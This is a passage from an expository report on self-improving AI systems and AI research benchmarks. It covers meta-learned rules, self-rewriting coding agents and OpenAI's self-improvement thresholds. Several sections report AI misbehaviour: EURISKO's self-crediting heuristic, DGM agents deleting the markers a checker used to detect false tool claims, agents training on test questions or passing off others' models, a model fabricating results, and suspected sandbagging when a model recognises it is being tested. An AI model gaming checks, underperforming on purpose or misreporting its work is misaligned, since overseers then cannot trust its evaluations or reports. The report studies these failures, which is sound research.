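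The Atari results are weaker evidence of a general learning rule than the other results, because the outer loop developed Disco57 on those same games. Only the agents were new. The unseen benchmarks are a fairer test, since their images and available actions were very different from Atari's. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights than the agents used to discover it.

Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, 34 billion in all. This is a lot of experience, but the computing involved is modest by the standards of large companies and a small fraction of what VeLO needed, even allowing for differences between chips. A leading AI company could easily afford such a search if the inner loop remained a video game, but if the inner loop were the training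 of a large language model, every agent in the population would be a major expense.

Outside tests of Disco103 have had mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard trained small agents on six tasks for 4 million steps each. Disco103 had a higher average score than DQN on two Atari games (874 against 409 on Qbert, for instance) but a lower one on the other four tasks (1.6 against 9.2 on Breakout, for instance). These agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, learned from a list of numbers instead of images, and had far less training. The results are therefore weak evidence of DiscoRL's best performance, but they suggest that the rule isn't a safe default for small jobs. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) likewise found, in 240 short runs, that the ranking of Disco103 and two other methods changed with the game.

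In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in a setting it had never trained for, with a partner that was also learning. In a navigation task, a hand-designed method called MAPPO led after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after a million. In a cooking game, MAPPO scored 18.5 with its usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. A short test with only familiar partners would have missed both advantages.

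More varied environments may produce better rules, so Gaspard tried to generate them automatically, using random neural networks as games. A rule trained on sixteen of these games improved on its random starting point in all 26 test games, but it scored below DQN on the six that people had designed. This was one inexpensive run, so it doesn't show whether random games could produce a competitive rule with more training.

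### Language models as the outer loop

Researchers can ask a language model to write a learning rule as code instead of training a network to act as the rule. Goldie and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including training a neural-network rule directly. They had OpenAI's o3-mini suggest changes to a known algorithm and gave it the results for each version. Such searches typically test tens of candidates, compared with thousands for blind evolution.

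The best method depended on the kind of rule. For replacing one part of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the language model's versions did worse than the trained networks on the training environments but better on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, which people had designed to work broadly. For a simple optimiser with easily understood inputs, the language model's versions did better on both training and new environments. For an optimiser with many unusual inputs, the language model's suggestions failed badly, and only the trained network used those inputs well.

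The language model also needed a good algorithm to start from and a learning rate tuned to each environment. In one case its best optimiser was very similar to Adam, the algorithm it started with. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the cost, and language models have improved a great deal since o3-mini, so the failure with many inputs may not last.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, HADA, that adds another level. HADA designs numerical optimisers that search for the lowest point of an unknown function in a limited number of trials. A small neural network learns to adjust each optimiser's settings while the optimiser runs. One language-model agent rewrites the code for this whole system, including how the network learns. A second agent rewrites both the first agent's instructions and its own.

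In 100 rounds, HADA raised the average score on 16 test functions from 0.883 for the starting design to 0.967, where a score of 1 means the optimiser found the lowest point. The best rival design scored 0.894. Yu and colleagues call HADA's result a 121.7% improvement over that rival, but they measure both designs from the score of the worst method, 0.834. HADA beat the worst method by a little more than twice as much as the rival did.

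The search also used results on the test set to guide its edits, so the 0.967 may be slightly too high. HADA carried over to other problems, including planning flight paths for drones. Its largest reported jump, from 0.918 to 0.971 in a quicker version of the test, came in round 63, after the second agent had edited its own instructions to check more carefully for new ideas. A single history of edits can't show that the jump depended on this self-editing. HADA's optimisers don't train neural networks, so its gains do not directly speed up AI development.

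### What the leading developers use

It isn't clear whether any leading AI company trains its main models with a meta-learned rule, since the companies publish little about their methods. Their publications mostly point to rules that people designed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes AdamW as the standard optimiser for language models and says leading developers also use Muon, for example in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models.

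Developers have good reasons to be cautious. A learned rule can fail in situations its designers never tested, and when the rule is a neural network, engineers have little idea why it failed. Results at small scale may also not hold at larger scale. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* tested its optimiser on about 10 billion tokens of text, while Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. A developer who tries a new optimiser on the full run risks months of computing to save perhaps a few per cent over Muon.

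### In-context learning

The most widely used form of learning to learn came from ordinary language-model training. Given the prompt "cat → chat, dog → chien, house →", a capable language model continues with "maison" without being told to translate into French. As in RL², the learning takes place in the activations.

Training to predict the next word provides the outer loop because most documents are small learning problems. A story introduces a character whose name comes up again, and a table repeats its format from row to row. A network that picks up these patterns early in a document will predict the rest better, so training rewards it for learning from context. Billions of documents give the network practice on a huge variety of tasks, whereas researchers had to construct the tasks for MAML and RL² by hand.

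OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) described learning a task from examples in the prompt as meta-learning, and showed that this ability was much stronger in larger models. Given a few worked examples, the version with 13 billion weights added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion weights was almost always right. Researchers could already predict quite well how a larger model's average error on the next word would fall, but they couldn't tell from that which tasks the model would be able to learn from a prompt.

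Some of the suddenness came from how researchers scored answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 50% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 12.5% of the time. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 73% of the time. Scoring each digit separately would have shown a steadier rise. GPT-2 could also already do some tasks from a prompt in 2019. So a careful observer might have expected in-context learning to improve with scale once it had appeared, even without knowing which tasks it would work for first.

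In 2018 it would have been hard to predict where the next large gain in learning to learn would come from. Someone forecasting its effects would naturally have followed MAML, architecture search and learned optimisers. Progress in those areas was little indication that predicting text would produce a learner that millions of people could teach with a few examples. Slow adoption of learned optimisers today is therefore weak evidence that learning to learn will have little effect on the pace of progress, because the next large gain may again come from a method that nobody classifies as meta-learning.

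## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

In most experiments on program search and learning to learn, the program that runs the search stays the same. For example, AlphaEvolve edits other programs, and people wrote the outer loop that trains DiscoRL. Some researchers have instead let a program edit its own code and then used the edited version for the next round. These experiments can test recursion directly by checking whether the edited program is better at making improvements.

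### EURISKO and STOP

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO grew out of AM, a program he wrote in the 1970s to look for interesting mathematical concepts. According to Ren and colleagues, AM in effect searched over small symbolic programs that stood for mathematical ideas. It rediscovered prime numbers, but Lenat had written all its heuristics, and they became less useful as it moved away from elementary mathematics. He designed EURISKO to find new heuristics. EURISKO gave each heuristic a number for its worth and stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another or even itself.

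EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleet won the US championship in 1981, and it won again with a new fleet in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. It could easily test each design in simulated battles. Lenat, who weeded out its bad ideas, thought he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown described one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, whose worth quickly rose almost to the maximum. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was an early case of reward hacking, and it was hard to prevent because the heuristics could edit any safeguard. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for the heuristics to edit.

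Lenat and Brown also explained why finding heuristics was harder than finding mathematical concepts. AM's concepts were short functions in Lisp, a programming language close to mathematics, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer, and small changes usually made them useless. Language models ease this problem because they can suggest sensible changes to long programs.

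In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to small algorithmic problems.

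With GPT-4, the average score rose over several rounds. The model rewrote the simple improver into versions of known search methods, such as genetic algorithms. One improved version also beat the original on five new kinds of problem. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell, so the same loop can make a program better or worse depending on the model that suggests the changes. GPT-4's weights never changed, so its gains would probably stop once it had no better search method to suggest.

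### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then goes through 80 rounds:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of past agents and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Even poor agents have some chance.
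2. **Find a weakness.** A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at test tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. **Edit.** The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. (On Polyglot, one of the two benchmarks, the tests are smaller.)
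5. **Store.** The agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace specific text, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the leading human-designed open-source agent, but not as good as the leading closed ones.

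Part of the measured gain on Polyglot came from selecting agents on a small test. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used in the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

The starting agent was also weak. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the SWE-bench search with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. The original scaffold evidently kept the newer model from using its abilities, so much of the DGM's gain came from removing that limitation. The improvements also carried over between benchmarks, but unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot to 28.9%, while the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

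In one ablation (a test that removes part of a system), Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. This version did worse because a bad edit made every later improvement harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

In another ablation, the original agent made every edit. The agents improved at first, but their gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the DGM's later agents were better at editing agents than the original was. But although the two versions ran for the same number of rounds, they may not have used the same amount of computation, because a more elaborate agent may use more for each edit.

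A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on SWE-bench took about two weeks. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the DGM to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Some agents improved their scores by removing the markers the checking program used to detect false claims, without fixing the problem.

### What later systems can change

The DGM's agents could rewrite their own code, but they could not change how the system chose parents, tested agents or turned logs into proposals. Some later systems gained more because people improved these fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and its descendants, because a good coding agent does not always have good descendants. Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks and its descendants solve 12 of 40, while agent B solves four of ten and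 its descendants solve 28 of 40. A scores higher than B, but A and its descendants together solve only 36% of their tasks, while B and its descendants solve 64%. HGM would usually choose B as the next parent.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept HGM's approach but gave the agent more evidence for each edit. HGM shows an agent the log of one failure. MGM can also show it logs of two of its own attempts at different tasks, or of attempts at the same task by two unrelated agents. If an agent fails two different tasks because it never runs the tests, seeing both logs makes the common cause easier to find.

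Liu and colleagues gave both HGM and MGM 200 task runs and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and MGM raised it to 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM finished at 73.3% and MGM at 78.3%, a difference of only three tasks, and results can vary a lot between runs. When they removed the comparison between unrelated agents from MGM, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than HGM, even though it still had more evidence.

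In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Each hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to modify, and the system could not change either.

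Hyperagents also improved at tasks other than coding, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated robot. Over five runs, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on new papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on a new robot task. The ordinary DGM, which is designed for coding, had a median score of 0 on both. When the researchers adapted its proposal step to these tasks by hand, it reached 0.59 and 0.35, which were not significantly different from the hyperagents' scores. The hyperagents had therefore done roughly the same work of adapting to each new kind of task that a person would otherwise have had to do.

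The meta agents gave themselves a memory and a way to track scores over time. In one run, the memory recorded that accuracy in judging papers had dropped from 61% to 52% within two generations because the latest agent was accepting 94% of them. The meta agent then wrote stricter rules for rejection.

The company Weco AI tried this kind of search on an agent that does research tasks, such as training machine learning models. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested every version with the same budget in dollars, so an agent could not improve its score just by spending more. They also graded each version on data it never saw. In eight days, their system AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 earned by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

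The final agent also matched or beat Weco's own agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. On a separate set of tasks about writing fast code for chips, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. Weco's human-designed agent, using a stronger language model, proposed all the revisions, so the run shows that one research agent can improve another, but not that an agent can improve itself.

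ELITE, which Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, searches for better agents without running them on tasks. In each round, it writes seven proposals for changing the current agent and carries out each one on a separate copy. Automatic checks remove any copy that does not run properly. A language model then reads the code of the remaining copies, selects changes that should work well together, and combines them in a new agent. In one case, the new agent combined one copy's ability to read a command's full output with another's ability to tell whether the command had failed. If the new agent passes basic checks, it replaces the old one before anyone knows whether it solves more tasks.

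### Whether the edited agents are better improvers

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues came close to a fair comparison between an old improver and a new one. They stopped meta agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks from editing themselves further. Each meta agent then had 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad maths problems, a task the meta agents had not developed on.

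Starting from the same simple task agent, the original meta agent had a median gain of 0 and the evolved meta agents had a median gain of 0.62. When the original meta agent started from an evolved task agent instead, its gain was only 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the better meta agents. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a system can improve its own ability to make improvements and apply that ability to a new kind of task.

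This result is still limited evidence of recursion. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain may have come from correcting that simple fault, which the original meta agent had failed to do. The meta agents also had the same number of attempts but may have used different amounts of computation.

The advantage also seems to shrink over time. When the meta agents kept editing themselves for 200 rounds, those that had already developed on other tasks reached a median score of 0.64, and those that started from scratch reached 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, so although the evolved meta agents started faster, it isn't clear that they could get any further. In another run, the system started with a strong human-designed grading agent and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

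Srikanth and colleagues also used one of AIDE²'s improved agents to propose the rewrites. It kept finding improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better at finding them than Weco's own agent. Chance affected both the proposals and their test results, and repeating the experiment enough times would have been too expensive.

The main ablations of MGM and ELITE do not include a version in which the original agent makes every edit, so they don't show whether the gains come from a better improver or from more rounds of improvement. Wu and colleagues surveyed many more systems and concluded that some have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that none has demonstrated reliable acceleration.

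### How soon the gains run out

In one run of ELITE, the largest gain came from the first accepted change. Ren, Rong and colleagues tested the run's agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro after the search had finished. The first change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, a gain of 13 tasks. The next four changes together added only three more tasks, bringing the score to 86.7%, and two of them made the agent worse.

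The starting agent again seems to have had some basic faults. In the first round, six of the seven separate edits raised the score to between 76.7% and 83.3%, before ELITE had combined any edits. If almost any sensible edit lets the agent solve at least ten more of the 60 tasks, the first gain is little help in predicting how large later gains will be.

The gains sometimes lasted longer. Ren, Rong and colleagues also started with mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, and used the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model. The score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted changes, and ten of those 11.7 points came after the first change. But even this experiment ran for only ten rounds, so it can't show whether the improvement would continue for hundreds.

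Gains on the tasks used in a search can also misrepresent progress. The table shows each system's average results over three runs with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM used their results on SWE-bench Pro to guide the search, but ELITE did not. No system used the other two benchmarks in its search.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Estimated cost |
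|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

DGM and HGM improved by more than 25 points on the tasks they had used in their search and hardly at all on the others. ELITE improved on all three. Ren, Rong and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven copies on tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. In a single run, it scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but 62.0% on Polyglot, below the starting agent's score.

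Searches that use task results do not always overfit in this way. MGM's agent, which had evolved on Polyglot, gained 10 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13 on a multi-language version of SWE-bench. HGM's agent lost three points on SWE-bench Pro and gained two on the multi-language version. MGM may have done better because comparing several attempts made it easier to find general faults, but these tests were also small.

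Changes to a scaffold can also improve an agent only so far, because the language model's weights stay the same. A better scaffold can help the model use its knowledge and correct its mistakes, but at some point further gains require a better model.

### Systems that change their own weights

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write its own training material. Given a passage, for example, the model might list facts that follow from it. A short training run on this list changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop trains the model to write more of the kind of material that led to better answers.

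On new passages, the trained model's material was about as useful as material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a narrow sense, SEAL had made the model better at improving itself. But the model had learned this through a fixed outer loop that people designed. During training, the researchers discarded the weight changes for individual passages after measuring their effect, so those changes did not build on one another. When they later applied a series of changes to the same model, it gradually forgot what it had learned from earlier passages.

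Absolute Zero (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, has one model write coding problems and solve them, and uses a Python interpreter to check the answers. Some problems require synthesizing a program from examples. The model earns a reward for correct solutions and another for writing problems. The reward for writing a problem is one minus the fraction of attempts that solve it, or zero if no attempt does, so a problem solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75. This encourages the model to write problems that are difficult but solvable.

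The model improved at maths and coding without any problems written by people, and larger models gained more. Results were nearly as good when the researchers trained the model only to solve problems, not to write them. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from practice with a reliable checker, rather than from a feedback loop in which a better solver also learned to write more useful problems. The learning procedure itself stayed the same throughout.

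In the Self-Rewriting experiment of November 2026, a model had more direct control because it edited its own weights. Each main session started from the original weights. But Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, reports that the model also improved over eight successive rounds. In another test, it repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. Smaller models either gained nothing or damaged themselves.

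Eight rounds of improvement would be evidence that such edits can add up. To show that the model had also become better at editing, the researchers would need to compare how well the original model and the eighth-round model improve the same weights. The repair is impressive, but a damaged model has much more room to improve than an intact one.

### The cost of verification

These systems depend on tests to decide which changes to keep. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which surveys 45 self-improving systems, finds that 69% use a test that a machine can check exactly, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. Running such a test can still cost far more than writing the change. Srikanth and colleagues found this with AIDE², so they used an expensive language model to propose changes and a cheaper one to run the agents they were testing.

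*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compares the tokens that several systems used to improve a coding agent with the tokens they used on the series of tasks the agent was working through at the time. In three of the systems, verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tokens used for improvement. Much of this verification consisted of rerunning old and new versions of the agent on tasks it had already done. In one series of 89 tasks, a system called EvoSkill used 182 million tokens on the tasks and 497 million on retesting versions it had already saved.

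One study compared these three systems with a much simpler method. After every four tasks, a language model looks at the failures and updates a note of up to 2,048 tokens, which the agent reads before later tasks. The method does no search and does not test the new note. Across two language models and two sets of tasks, it was at least as accurate as the three more elaborate systems and used about two-thirds fewer tokens on average.

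For example, on 89 tasks with one model, the agent solved 69.7% without self-improvement and 78.7% with the note. Meta-Harness, a system that rewrites the scaffold's code, solved 77.5%, one task fewer than with the note. It used 763 million tokens, compared with 215 million for the note. Across all the experiments, more than half of the tokens Meta-Harness used for improvement went to versions of the agent that it never used again.

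Expensive systems would compare better in some real uses. A company that runs the same agent on millions of tasks can spread the cost of improving it over all of them, while these experiments had only 89 or 105 tasks in each set. Also, nearly all the tokens that EvoSkill and Meta-Harness used for improvement were input, which usually costs less than text the language model writes. Zhang, Li and Wang did not test the DGM or its successors. Still, a search has to find something better than a short note to justify its cost, and these three systems did not find anything better.

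ELITE avoids most of this cost by not running agents on tasks, but it still needs some verification. Without its basic checks, its average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's. The checks cannot detect when an agent that runs properly has become worse at its job, so ELITE sometimes accepted harmful changes.

Smaller improvements take more tasks to verify. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and a researcher wants the difference between their scores to be at least twice its typical random error. Detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 200 tasks per agent, but detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 5,000. Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce these numbers, but halving the improvement still roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. If later improvements are smaller, each confirmed improvement will cost more unless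 the agent becomes much better at finding them or testing becomes much cheaper.

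## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

The self-rewriting agents mostly worked on their own scaffolds. AI research also involves writing training code, running experiments on new models and deciding which experiments are worth running. Several benchmarks give an agent a piece of this work and compare the result with a reference solution or with what people achieve. These tests range from tightly specified ones, in which the designers supply the program to improve, the computer that runs it and the measure of success, to open-ended ones, in which they supply little more than a research question.

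### Making code faster

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, tests whether a language model can write faster kernels for 250 pieces of neural-network code. A test program checks that each new kernel gives the same output as the original code, then times it. The score is the share of tasks on which the kernel is both correct and faster than the original. The best models of the time succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the tasks when given only one attempt at each.

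Anthropic uses a larger program for a similar test. The agent receives working code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and has to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the speed-up over the starting code. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

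That is about four doublings in eleven months, faster than any of the published estimates of algorithmic progress in general. But the size of a speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. A program can run 52 times as fast only if at least 98% of its original running time was avoidable. AlphaEvolve saved only 1% of the time on Gemini's training code, which was already heavily tuned. The human figure covers only what a person can do in about a working day. Someone who made the code 4 times as fast in that time might or might not speed it up much more in a second day.

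The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024, is closer to research. Contestants train a language model with about 124 million weights until its error on held-out text falls to a fixed level, and the fastest run on eight Nvidia H100 chips wins. They may change the network, the optimiser and the code. The record time fell from 45 minutes to under three minutes in about a year. The contest produced Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2, so work on a small task can lead to methods that matter for very large models.

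In 2025, researchers at Meta turned 19 of the contest's records into a test. An agent received the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next, with hints ranging from rough pseudocode to a detailed description of the improvement. The agents struggled even with the detailed hints. OpenAI now uses its own NanoGPT task. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls its score on that task "a huge jump".

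Part of such a jump could come from memory, because the contest's winning code is on the internet and a model trained after a record was set may have read how it was achieved. Applying a known technique correctly is useful engineering, and agents in the Meta test couldn't always do it in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that a model could find a new technique.

### Training a better model

In MLE-Bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, an agent enters 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a dataset. The agent has to clean the data, choose a method, train a model and submit predictions for examples whose answers it hasn't seen. It earns a medal if its score would have earned one in the original competition. In large competitions, that means finishing in roughly the top tenth. The best agent at launch combined OpenAI's o1-preview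 with a scaffold from Weco AI and won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

METR's RE-Bench, from the same year, compared agents and people on seven research engineering tasks under different time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents found easy gains quickly, while people kept improving. Those models are now two years old, so the crossover at eight hours is out of date, but the comparison still shows that the winner can depend on how long a test lasts.

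PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can do post-training, the further training that developers use to make a new language model better at following instructions and solving problems. Before post-training, a model can continue a text but is poor at both. Ben Rank and colleagues gave agents a small model that had not been post-trained, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark, such as a set of maths problems. The agents had to find or write their own training data. In results from early 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

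The developers in this comparison had far more computing power and time than the agents, but they had to make a model that was good at many tasks, while each agent could concentrate on a single benchmark. The agents still won sometimes. One of them, based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, raised a Google model's score to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that somebody else had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. Test designers can block each method once they know about it, but stronger models find more of them. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts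 as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI also acknowledged cases of the model "fabricating research results".

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI uses tests like these to decide how dangerous a model might be. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling risky capabilities, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either an agent that is better than any human research scientist or a generation's worth of progress in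 a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. METR had also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical and could not fully automate AI research. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, making it the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released to outside users. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version of GPT-6.2 OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 23 November also meets the High threshold.

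OpenAI based the rating on five evaluations, in two stages:

| Evaluation | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that is faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
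| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained language model on a given task, with fixed time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and predict held-out examples, for a rank against reference solutions |

Two of these tests are harder to pass from memory than the public benchmarks. The failed experiments come from inside OpenAI, so their causes are unlikely to appear in a textbook or on a website. Much less code has also been published for a company's own chip than for Nvidia's.

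However, OpenAI's High threshold describes how much more its researchers get done, which the evaluations don't measure. A model could train excellent classifiers for old competitions without making any researcher faster if it were too slow or expensive, or if its work were too much trouble to check. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests don't give a great picture alone but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. That is reasonable, though outsiders can't examine that experience.

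Mowshowitz observes that Sol and Astra score very close together on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, a general measure of capability, although several other tests separate them clearly. Either ability at research tasks can change without moving the index much, or Sol is only just below the threshold for High. A small improvement can take a model across a threshold, so the step to High between July and November doesn't mean that the models' usefulness for research jumped.

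Test scores can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz suspects that the model held back on some of the biology tests for this reason. He has no direct proof, and the weak results might reflect weak ability. Underperformance of this kind could undermine only findings that a model has not reached a threshold.

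### Reproducing published research

In all five evaluations, OpenAI chose the problem and the measure of success. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) leaves somewhat more to the agent, which has to reproduce the main results of a machine learning paper from the text alone by writing all the code and running the experiments. OpenAI chose 20 papers from a leading conference and, with help from their authors, divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, such as whether the code computes a particular quantity correctly. A language model checks each requirement.

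The best agent at launch, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the credit. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for an agent based on o1. The task is hard even for people with this training, but it tests execution, because the original researchers had already decided what to study, which experiments would settle it and what the results meant.

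Some researchers have tried to test the whole research process by having an AI system write a paper and sending it to reviewers. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at a major conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company then withdrew it as planned. But workshops accept a large share of submissions and reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so an AI system that can produce hundreds of papers will get some accepted by luck.

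### Two open-ended research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tests agents with a "shadow evaluation", a method meant to avoid both narrow tasks and unreliable reviewers. An agent receives the central research question of a good paper that is finished but unpublished. It works on the question independently, and then the paper's authors grade the result. This way, the agent cannot have read the answer, and the graders know the question as well as anyone.

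The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of credit for calling language models. They completed all the engineering without human help but did not make substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

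The engineering worked, so the failures lay elsewhere in the research. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that today's agents struggle with critical parts of the research process. For example, suppose an agent is asked why a training method helps some models and harms others. It could train fifty models without a bug, plot the results neatly, and still not learn why, because every model that the method helped was also larger than the rest. Software tests would not detect this problem, but a good researcher would notice that size might explain the whole pattern and would train a few more models to test that explanation.

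A larger budget might have helped, since six days is short compared with the months people usually spend on a paper. But an agent that runs uninformative experiments will mostly use extra money to run more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, which makes it less likely that the failure was specific to one company's model.

Two questions are a very small sample. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both of a randomly chosen pair a quarter of the time. If the agents had failed on all of twenty questions, the researchers could be fairly confident that the true success rate was below about 14%. The papers are also an unusual sample, because each contains a question on which somebody had already made progress. Human researchers also fail at many projects, but they don't submit those to conferences.

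The grades may also be biased. An author who has spent months on one approach may undervalue a different one, and the authors knew that they were grading an AI system. Still, the two cases show that an agent can complete every technical step of a research project, and so succeed on a benchmark that scores only those steps, without producing anything its field would want.

### Ten alignment failures

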